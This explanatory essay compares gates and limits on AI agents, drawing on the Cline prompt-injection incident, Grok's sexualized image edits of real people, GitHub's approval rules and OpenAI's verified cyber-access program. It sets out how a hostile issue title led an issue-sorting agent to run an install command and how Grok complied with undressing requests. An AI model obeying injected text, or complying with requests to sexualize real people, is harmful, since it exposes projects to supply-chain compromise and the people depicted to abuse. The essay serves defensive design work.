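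Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3 that matched the cache technique. But Bargury could not recover the scripts the package would have run, so the step from the issue to the stolen token remains an inference. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route but does not claim to have confirmed it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes an unknown actor who "reportedly" exploited the agent. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, which would explain the mild payload.

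### Where the chain could have broken

If the obvious route is the right one, the attacker needed every step to work, and several controls could have stopped the unauthorized release.

| What the attack needed | Control that would have broken this link | Could the agent still sort outsiders' issues? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's issue starts the agent | A gate that requires write access | No |
| The agent runs an installation command | Removing the command tool | Yes |
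| The release workflow loads files from the shared cache | Keeping release workflows off the cache | Yes |
| A nightly token can publish the main release | A separate package and publisher for nightly versions | Yes |
| The stolen token still works on February 17 | Revoking the right token | Yes |

claude-code-action already had a gate, but Cline's maintainers had turned it off, which few users of the action do. Until mid-January, an outsider's App could have bypassed the gate through the flaw RyotaK found. The January 28 issue came later and from an ordinary account, so the gate should have stopped it before the model read the title, had it been on.

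But Cline had added the agent to answer the public. With the gate on, the agent would have sorted only issues opened by people with write access, who need the least help. Everyone else would effectively have had no agent, which is what Cline chose on February 9. Maintainers could instead have approved each issue with a label. They would probably have noticed the instruction, which was in plain view in the title, but they would have had to look at every issue before the agent could sort it.

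The automatic sorting would still have worked without the command tool. The hostile title would still have reached the model, which might well have tried to obey it but could not have installed the package. Khan also recommended removing the tools for writing and editing files, leaving only file reading and the few GitHub commands that sorting requires. That is sensible, because a misled agent might otherwise write commands into a file that a later step runs.

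The drawback of this limit is that an agent without commands can't run the software to reproduce a bug. Even with the limit, an outsider could have got the agent to post a misleading reply. They might also have stolen the model key, because Microsoft later showed that the component's file-reading tool could reach it. A thief can run up a bill with a model key until the owner cancels it, but that is a much smaller problem than a stolen publishing token.

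Keeping the release workflow off the cache would have protected the releases even after the outsider had taken over the agent's machine, though each build would have taken a few minutes longer. Cline's maintainers may have thought the agent's narrow GitHub token already separated it from their releases. But the token's permissions don't control the cache, so the agent could still affect releases through it, which was hard to see from the workflow file.

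A separate package and publisher for nightly versions would have limited the damage but not prevented the theft. The outsider could still have published a bad nightly version, but it would have reached only users who had chosen to test nightly versions.

By February 9 the attacker probably already had the token, so it was too late for closing the gate or removing the agent's tools to help, but revoking the token still could. The most reliable way to check that it had been revoked would have been to try the exposed token and see whether npm refused it.

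Cline told Khan that its production releases also required a maintainer's approval. That gate didn't stop the attacker, who published directly to npm instead of through the project's release workflow. But the unusual route made the release easy to spot, and Likhith's company flagged it after 14 minutes. Cline has since switched npm publishing to credentials tied to its GitHub workflow, which should leave no long-lived token to steal.

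Of these controls, removing the command tool looks like the best single choice for the agent itself. It would have stopped the attack before any outside code ran, and the agent could still have done the job Cline added it for.

### Grok's two restrictions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On X, a user can tag Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. In December 2025 xAI let it edit images, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that at the peak in early January, users made thousands of these requests an hour. Users asked openly and Grok complied, so they didn't need a prompt injection.

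X first tried to deter users by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (*X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*). The warning did not restrict who could use the tool or what it could make.

On January 9, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that xAI had limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company did this to prevent abuse by anonymous users. The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that subscribers have given X their names and payment details, but people without a subscription could still make images in Grok's separate app and on its website. The British prime minister's office called the change "insulting" to victims and said it merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

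X added a runtime limit on January 14. It said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that the restriction applied to all X users, including those who paid. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing restriction wasn't yet working.

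Regulators had become involved by then. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* reports that Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X. The European Commission opened its own in early 2026.

### What a payment gate can do about paying users

A payment check reveals little about what a user will ask for, but it keeps out people who won't pay, makes the remaining users easier to identify, and makes it more expensive to return after a ban. Press reports on January 9 described a noticeable drop in explicit images from Grok, so the gate may well have reduced the abuse, but it could not block requests from subscribers.

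Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured what got through both restrictions. From February 19 to March 27 they sampled public conversations with Grok on X, including 50,041 in which it had made an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged likely cases, and a person reviewed each one. In 1,526 conversations, about 3% of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had made it. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some of those images may have been consensual.

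These conversations took place after X limited the feature to subscribers, so the people asking had presumably passed the payment gate. The study can't show how much the gate helped, because it has no sample from before January 9. Even an earlier percentage wouldn't be enough to measure the effect. If the gate had kept out 90% of both abusive and ordinary users, the number of abusive images would have fallen by about 90%, but their share of all images would have stayed the same.

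X could have made better use of the gate by closing it to people who had already misused the tool. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, of whom 170 had made more than one such image. Those 170 users were responsible for 857 cases, including each user's first. If X had removed every user after a first case, and nobody had returned under another account, it would have prevented

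857 − 170 = 687

of the cases, or 45%. The true share could be higher, because a sample misses some of each user's other requests. Bans like these work better with a payment gate, since a new account costs money. But they can't prevent anyone's first image, and the person in that image has already been harmed.

### Why the limit leaked

Stopping first offenses requires a limit on what Grok makes. X's limit was the right kind of control, but it was incomplete, partly because of its scope. X had promised that the public Grok account would stop editing such images, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* says the account was no longer producing them in the same numbers.

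The chatbot itself still produced sexualized images after X announced the restrictions. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded pictures of themselves and asked Grok for sexualized versions, often saying that the person in the picture didn't consent. According to dev.ua, Grok fulfilled 45 of the 55 requests in the first round, between January 14 and 16.

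The cases Fontana and colleagues found involved the public account, so gaps in scope can't explain them. Many users asked for small changes, such as an open button, a different pose or a see-through fabric. Such a request can look harmless without the photograph. Software enforcing X's rule has to judge whether the picture shows a real person and whether the result is sexual. Even the three researchers who labeled a test sample sometimes disagreed about both.

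Removing Cline's command tool would have required no such judgment. The closest equivalent for Grok would be to remove image editing altogether, which would also block harmless requests. In the sample, about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image were confirmed cases of this abuse.

In both incidents, a limit suited the problem better than a gate. Cline's agent was meant to serve strangers, so a gate would have shut out its intended users. On X, paying users were making the images, so a gate that admitted them could do little to stop it. In the expected-loss model, these users count as insiders, whose harmful runs a gate does not prevent.

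Two cases can't establish a rule, and these two favor limits partly because both became news only after people who could start the tool caused harm. When a gate stops a stranger's message, there is usually no incident to report. The Cline result also depends on the agent's job. An agent that repairs code needs to run commands, so it would be useless without them, and if only the maintainers use it, a write-access gate would cause them almost no inconvenience.

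## What does a closed gate cost, and how can an agent stay open to strangers?

On a public project, a gate that admits only maintainers mostly turns away people the project wants to hear from. A newcomer who reports a crash gets no answer from the agent. A customer writing to a support inbox for the first time has to wait for an employee. Someone who files a ticket from outside GitHub can't pass a check that looks up a GitHub role. Maintainers also lose time if they approve each outsider's run by hand.

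Owners can easily overlook these drawbacks. When a gate drops a stranger's message, the stranger may never learn why, and the owner sees only an idle agent. The clearest complaints about such a gate concern a rule GitHub introduced in 2021 for ordinary CI, well before projects ran agents in their workflows.

### GitHub's rule for first-time contributors

In early 2021, attackers were mining cryptocurrency on GitHub's servers. They copied a project, added mining code, and opened a pull request, which started the project's workflows and ran the code. The Record's *GitHub investigating crypto mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure* cites Perdok, whose projects were targeted this way. Perdok saw a single attack start as many as 100 miners and found an account that had opened hundreds of malicious pull requests.

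Project owners could suffer as well, because GitHub sometimes penalized their accounts for the mining. In April, GitHub (2021) announced that it would instead penalize the account that held the attacker's copy of the project. It also announced that when someone contributed to a project for the first time, no workflow would run on their pull request until a collaborator with write access approved it.

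Each approval covered one commit, a saved version of the code. This kept an attacker from getting harmless code approved and then adding a miner. But if a newcomer needed five attempts to fix a failing test, a maintainer had to approve five runs.

Maintainers couldn't turn the rule off at first, and some objected within a week. In *GitHub actions restrictions*, a thread on the mailing list of the scientific software project SciPy, Polat (2021) reported many complaints in a private feedback group for maintainers. Polat said it was tiring for large projects to "go through and click every PR", and that GitHub was pushing its problem onto them. Someone had proposed requiring approval only for changes to sensitive files, such as workflow files. Polat doubted that this would stop malicious code. The doubt was reasonable, because a workflow that runs a project's tests will run whatever the contributor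 puts in them.

Ralf replied in the same thread that the rule was "a very small price to pay for free CI". Travis CI, another service, had almost completely withdrawn its support for open-source projects, and Ralf said this had caused months of pain.

In July 2021, in response to feedback, GitHub added settings that let maintainers configure the approval requirement for a repository or a whole organization (GitHub, 2021). According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, GitHub deletes any run that has waited more than 30 days for approval.

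Some maintainers wanted the rule, while others found ways around it. Brandes (2022), in *Workflow approval for first time contributors*, proposed turning it on for the main repository of Jenkins, an automation tool, because bad pull requests wasted computing resources even when they did no other harm. *Auto approve workflow action*, by the developer mheap, describes a tool that approves every waiting run unless the pull request edits a workflow file. Maintainers no longer have to approve those runs by hand, but they lose much of the protection because an attacker can put cryptocurrency mining code in a test.

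### What newcomers lose

Contributors had to wait for approval to find out whether their code worked. In *Sprockets-rails PR needs approval to run CI*, Fred asked on the Ruby on Rails forum who could approve a CI run, because without one Fred couldn't be confident in the change. A Flyte contributor wrote in *Is there a process/way to make sure that a run of...* that approval sometimes took days. One of Flyte's checks didn't work on the contributor's own computer, so the contributor had to wait for approval to see its result.

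In February 2024, Johan complained about the approval rule to developers of the D programming language in *Please remove github workflow approval on dlang-community repositories*. Johan had submitted a simple change and waited hours for approval, then learned that a parenthesis was missing. An automatic run would probably have found the mistake while Johan was still working on the change. Johan called the experience "very demotivating" and expected it to discourage people from contributing again. The next day, another developer changed the setting for the whole organization.

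GitHub treated its own agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor, so a person had to approve the workflows that tested its code. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that this slowed down feedback and lets administrators skip the approval "despite the risks". In July, GitHub (2026) introduced a narrower hold for public repositories, which stops only runs that look malicious. If GitHub identifies those runs accurately, most newcomers will never notice the hold.

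Approval is more useful to a project that runs an agent on pull requests. Isbarov and colleagues note that until someone approves a run, it can't spend money on the model, leak credentials or produce a misleading review. But they also point out that reviews then have to wait for a person instead of starting automatically.

### What nobody has measured

These complaints show that the rule annoyed some people, but not how many contributors it drove away. Research on pull requests suggests that delays matter. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) found that contributors replied sooner when maintainers' first response came sooner. It also cites earlier work linking the speed of that first response to whether contributors come back. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021), a study of abandoned pull requests, concludes that more obstacles probably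 lead to more abandonment. One participant in that study recommended automatic CI to make contributing easier.

Neither study isolates the effect of the approval rule. Slow projects may also be disorganized or unfriendly, and people might leave them even if every run started automatically. A better test would compare first-time contributors before and after April 2021, with returning contributors as the comparison group because the original rule didn't affect them. If newcomers became less likely to finish a pull request while returning contributors did not, the rule would be a plausible cause. No one appears to have published this comparison.

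The evidence for agents is even more limited. Surapani and colleagues find no agreed way to evaluate controls that narrow an agent's permissions. They argue that researchers should measure false denials, user burden and delay as well as the attacks a control prevents. Gates need the same measurements, but logs of skipped runs can't yet provide them because they don't separate runs a gate blocked from runs skipped for other reasons.

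### Wider access for verified users

OpenAI's cybersecurity program leaves the company's ordinary models open and restricts access to more permissive ones. It controls who can use a model rather than who can start each run, but like a gate on runs, it excludes people who can't prove who they are.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the program in February, argued that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or exploit them. If the model refuses everyone, it blocks defenders along with attackers. Verifying users lets OpenAI treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting models to verifying users.

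In August OpenAI divided the program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen other users' requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as developing exploits or bypassing a login.

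| Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue approval makes almost no difference, because the model still refuses after OpenAI removes the filters. OpenAI recommends Blue for more common defensive tasks, such as analyzing malware and reviewing code. The test doesn't cover those tasks, so it can't show how much ordinary security work the filters block.

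Applicants must verify their identity and accept monitoring and restrictions on use. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals also need an eligible paid plan and a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. Requiring the key is sensible because it makes an approved account harder to steal. But people without a paid plan can't join as individuals, even if their work is legitimate.

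OpenAI says models with fewer safeguards carry extra misuse and misalignment risks, so it also advises approved users to isolate these models and review their actions. It restricted access more tightly for a stronger model, Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported in September that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

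### Objections to verified access

Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, gives the arguments for and against gating in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. The strongest argument for a gate is that a capable model gives unskilled attackers expertise that used to take years to acquire. A gate can reduce the number of people able to attack and give defenders more time, though it won't stop the most determined attackers.

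Baloo nevertheless thinks such gates hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while small security teams may lose the tool that would have made up for their lack of staff. Baloo compares this to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in Baloo's view mainly delayed defenders. The worry is reasonable, but it weakens the further open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones, because the gate then keeps more capability from attackers too.

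Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has already run into this problem. Forkast reports that people investigating a breach there found commercial models couldn't distinguish their investigation from the attack, and switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own machines. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, says "almost everyone" who defends networks is outside a trusted-access program.

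Approved users can lose access by mistake, too. Five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error.

Others object to AI companies deciding who gets access. Panelists quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* broadly agreed that the companies' internal decisions aren't enough for a national security problem. An AI company might treat the operator of a small water system as an unimportant customer even when the case is urgent for the country.

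OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services, as OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes. It has also extended the program to NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Subsidies lower the cost of access, but defenders who apply during a breach still have to wait for it.

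OpenAI's announcements don't report how many legitimate applicants it has rejected or how many attackers the checks have stopped. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the program excludes the right people.

### A weak agent for strangers, a strong one for maintainers

A software project can also let anyone start an agent with few powers but require a maintainer's approval for a more powerful one.

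Suppose a stranger reports a crash. The report starts the first agent, which can read the public code, choose a label from a short list and post one of several prepared replies. The agent labels the report as a likely bug and asks the stranger for the software's version number. A maintainer reads the report and adds the "agent-fix" label, which starts a second agent that can propose a code change. The stranger gets a quick response, and the maintainer decides only whether a repair is worth attempting.

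In GitHub Agentic Workflows, this takes two workflow files. The first admits everyone, so its other limits need to be strict. The second keeps the default role check.

The main weakness is that hostile text can pass from the first agent to the second. If the first agent writes a summary, a planted instruction may survive in it, and the second agent may trust the summary because it came from the project's own software. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that labels recording where text came from stay attached when an agent summarizes the text or passes it on. Only someone authorized to remove the labels should be able to. In Silverlock's design, a new task that receives unclassified material starts with reduced permissions or doesn't start at all.

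A simpler precaution is to let the first agent pass on only a label and an issue number, but the second agent still has to read the stranger's report to fix the crash. The maintainer could describe the bug in a new issue and have the second agent read only that, although this takes longer and may leave out useful details from the error log. Otherwise, the project has to rely on the second agent's runtime limits, such as permission to propose code but not merge it.

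The first agent may also have more power than it seems to, as the issue-sorting agents did in RyotaK's scenario and at Cline. The maintainers need to check that it can't change anything the second agent later uses.

### Permissions that the starter and the agent share

Another way to admit strangers safely is to give each run only the permissions that both its starter and the agent have, as Cloudflare's design does. Write P(u) for what user u may do and P(a) for what the agent may do. The run may do

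P(u) ∩ P(a).

This solves the confused deputy problem for the person who starts the run. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking every action against the agent's identity and the authority the user has given it, both as they stand at that moment. If the user loses a permission halfway through a long run, the agent should lose it too.

Applied strictly, this rule would make an issue-sorting agent useless to strangers. GitHub doesn't let ordinary outside users add labels, so an agent acting for one of them couldn't add labels either. The owner has to grant everyone a small set of extra actions, G, that they can take only through the agent. The run may then do

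(P(u) ∪ G) ∩ P(a).

For the first agent in the two-stage design, G might contain only two actions: adding one of five labels and posting a prepared reply. Each action added to G lets strangers use a little more of the owner's authority, so G should include only actions the owner would let anyone trigger. When an email comes from someone with no account, P(u) is empty and the agent can use only the actions in G.

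The rule gives less protection when a maintainer starts the run, because a maintainer is allowed to do almost everything the agent can. An attacker whose text reaches the model during that run can exploit all those permissions.

It also works poorly when several people share an agent, and reusing saved answers adds to the risk. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue data but Bob isn't. If Bob asks a question Alice has already asked, the software might give him an answer it prepared with her permissions.

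### Limits on each person who starts the agent

A project can also limit how many runs each person may start and how much those runs may cost. OpenAI's troubleshooting page, for example, mentions usage or budget limits as part of how an organization sets up trusted access.

A daily limit on runs per person would have reduced GitHub's mining problem, because an account that opened hundreds of pull requests could have started only a few runs. But Perdok saw one attack start up to 100 miners, so the limit should also cover computing time or spending.

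Suppose each account may start r runs a day, each costing at most c. An attacker with k accounts can spend up to

k × r × c

a day. With three runs per account and the $1.11 that Isbarov and colleagues measured for a pull request when the agent complied, one account can spend $3.33 a day and 100 accounts can spend $333. Because new accounts are free, the project needs an overall budget as well.

An attacker can also use up an overall budget, which shuts out genuine strangers for the rest of the day. The project could reserve part of the budget for people who have contributed before. During an attack, first-time contributors would still be locked out, but the agent would keep working for everyone else.

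The software also has to track spending correctly when runs overlap. If $2 remains and ten runs start together, each may pass the budget check and spend the same $2. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends reserving the amount before a run begins, and using a shared reservation when one agent starts several others. Without the shared reservation, a stranger with a $2 limit could start a run that launches five helpers, each with its own $2.

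These limits control cost and volume but not the harm from a single run. A limit of three runs a day won't stop an attacker who needs only one issue to steal a publishing token.

### Trying a gate before closing it

Maintainers can estimate how many runs a new gate would block by first running it in report-only mode, as GitHub's evaluate mode allows. They could then check a sample of those runs to see how many were useful, which would provide some of the missing evidence on false denials.

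The trigger stays as open as before during the trial, so a trial is a poor response to an attack in progress. A few weeks of reports may also miss a workflow that runs once a year. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, so a maintainer shouldn't admit an account only because it appears in the report every day.

A project that wants to try opening a gate can set an end date. GitHub Agentic Workflows can make a workflow stop after a fixed period, such as seven days, so the experiment ends even if the maintainers forget about it.

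### A project with 200 issues a month

The following example uses invented numbers to compare these choices. A project gets 200 issues a month, 50 from people with write access and 150 from outsiders. Three of the outsiders' issues are hostile. The project wants an agent to sort every issue and try to fix likely bugs, so the full agent can change code.

A maintainer takes two minutes to approve an outsider's run and five to sort an issue by hand. Maintainers catch half of the hostile issues they review. In the two-stage design, the weak agent sorts all outsiders' issues and marks 30 as likely bugs. A maintainer reviews those 30 before the strong agent can start.

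| Design | Genuine issues an agent handles | Maintainer time per month | Hostile issues that reach the agent that can change code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trigger | 197 | None | 3 |
| Closed to outsiders | 50 | 12.5 hours, sorting by hand | 0 |
| Approval of every outside run | 197 | 5 hours | 1.5 on average |
| Two-stage | 197 | 1 hour | 0.3 to 1.5 on average |

The closed gate takes the most maintainer time, because someone still has to sort 150 issues. If nobody does, the maintainers save the 12.5 hours, but the outsiders get no response. The estimates for all the designs exclude time spent on repairs.

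Approving every outside run takes 150 × 2 = 300 minutes, or five hours. That is less than sorting the issues by hand, but the comparison makes approval look better than it is, because a maintainer who has read an issue carefully enough to approve it could often add the right label immediately, without an agent. Approval makes more sense before a repair, where two minutes of reading might save an hour of programming.

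Outsiders also wait longer for approval than you would guess from the five hours. If a maintainer reviews the waiting runs once a day, and issues arrive at any hour, the average wait is about 12 hours. In the two-stage design, every outsider gets the weak agent's response immediately, and only the 30 likely bugs wait for a person.

The two-stage design's exposure depends on how attackers write their issues. If hostile issues are no more likely than others to look like bugs, 3 × 30/150 = 0.6 of them reach a maintainer in an average month, and half of those, or 0.3, get through. But an attacker who knows about the design will write a convincing bug report. If all three hostile issues are among the 30, 1.5 get through, the same as if every run needed approval.

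The maintainers could use some of the time they save to read more carefully. At four minutes for each of the 30 reports, review would take two hours a month. If closer reading raised the share of hostile issues they caught from half to two-thirds, one of the three hostile issues would get through on average, even if all three looked like bug reports.

All three hostile issues still reach the weak agent. If it can only add a label and post a prepared reply, they will probably cause a few mislabeled issues and a small bill. If it can run commands, as Cline's could, the strong agent's gate may not protect the project at all. The two-stage design looks like the best choice for this project, as long as the weak agent can't run commands or change anything the strong agent relies on.
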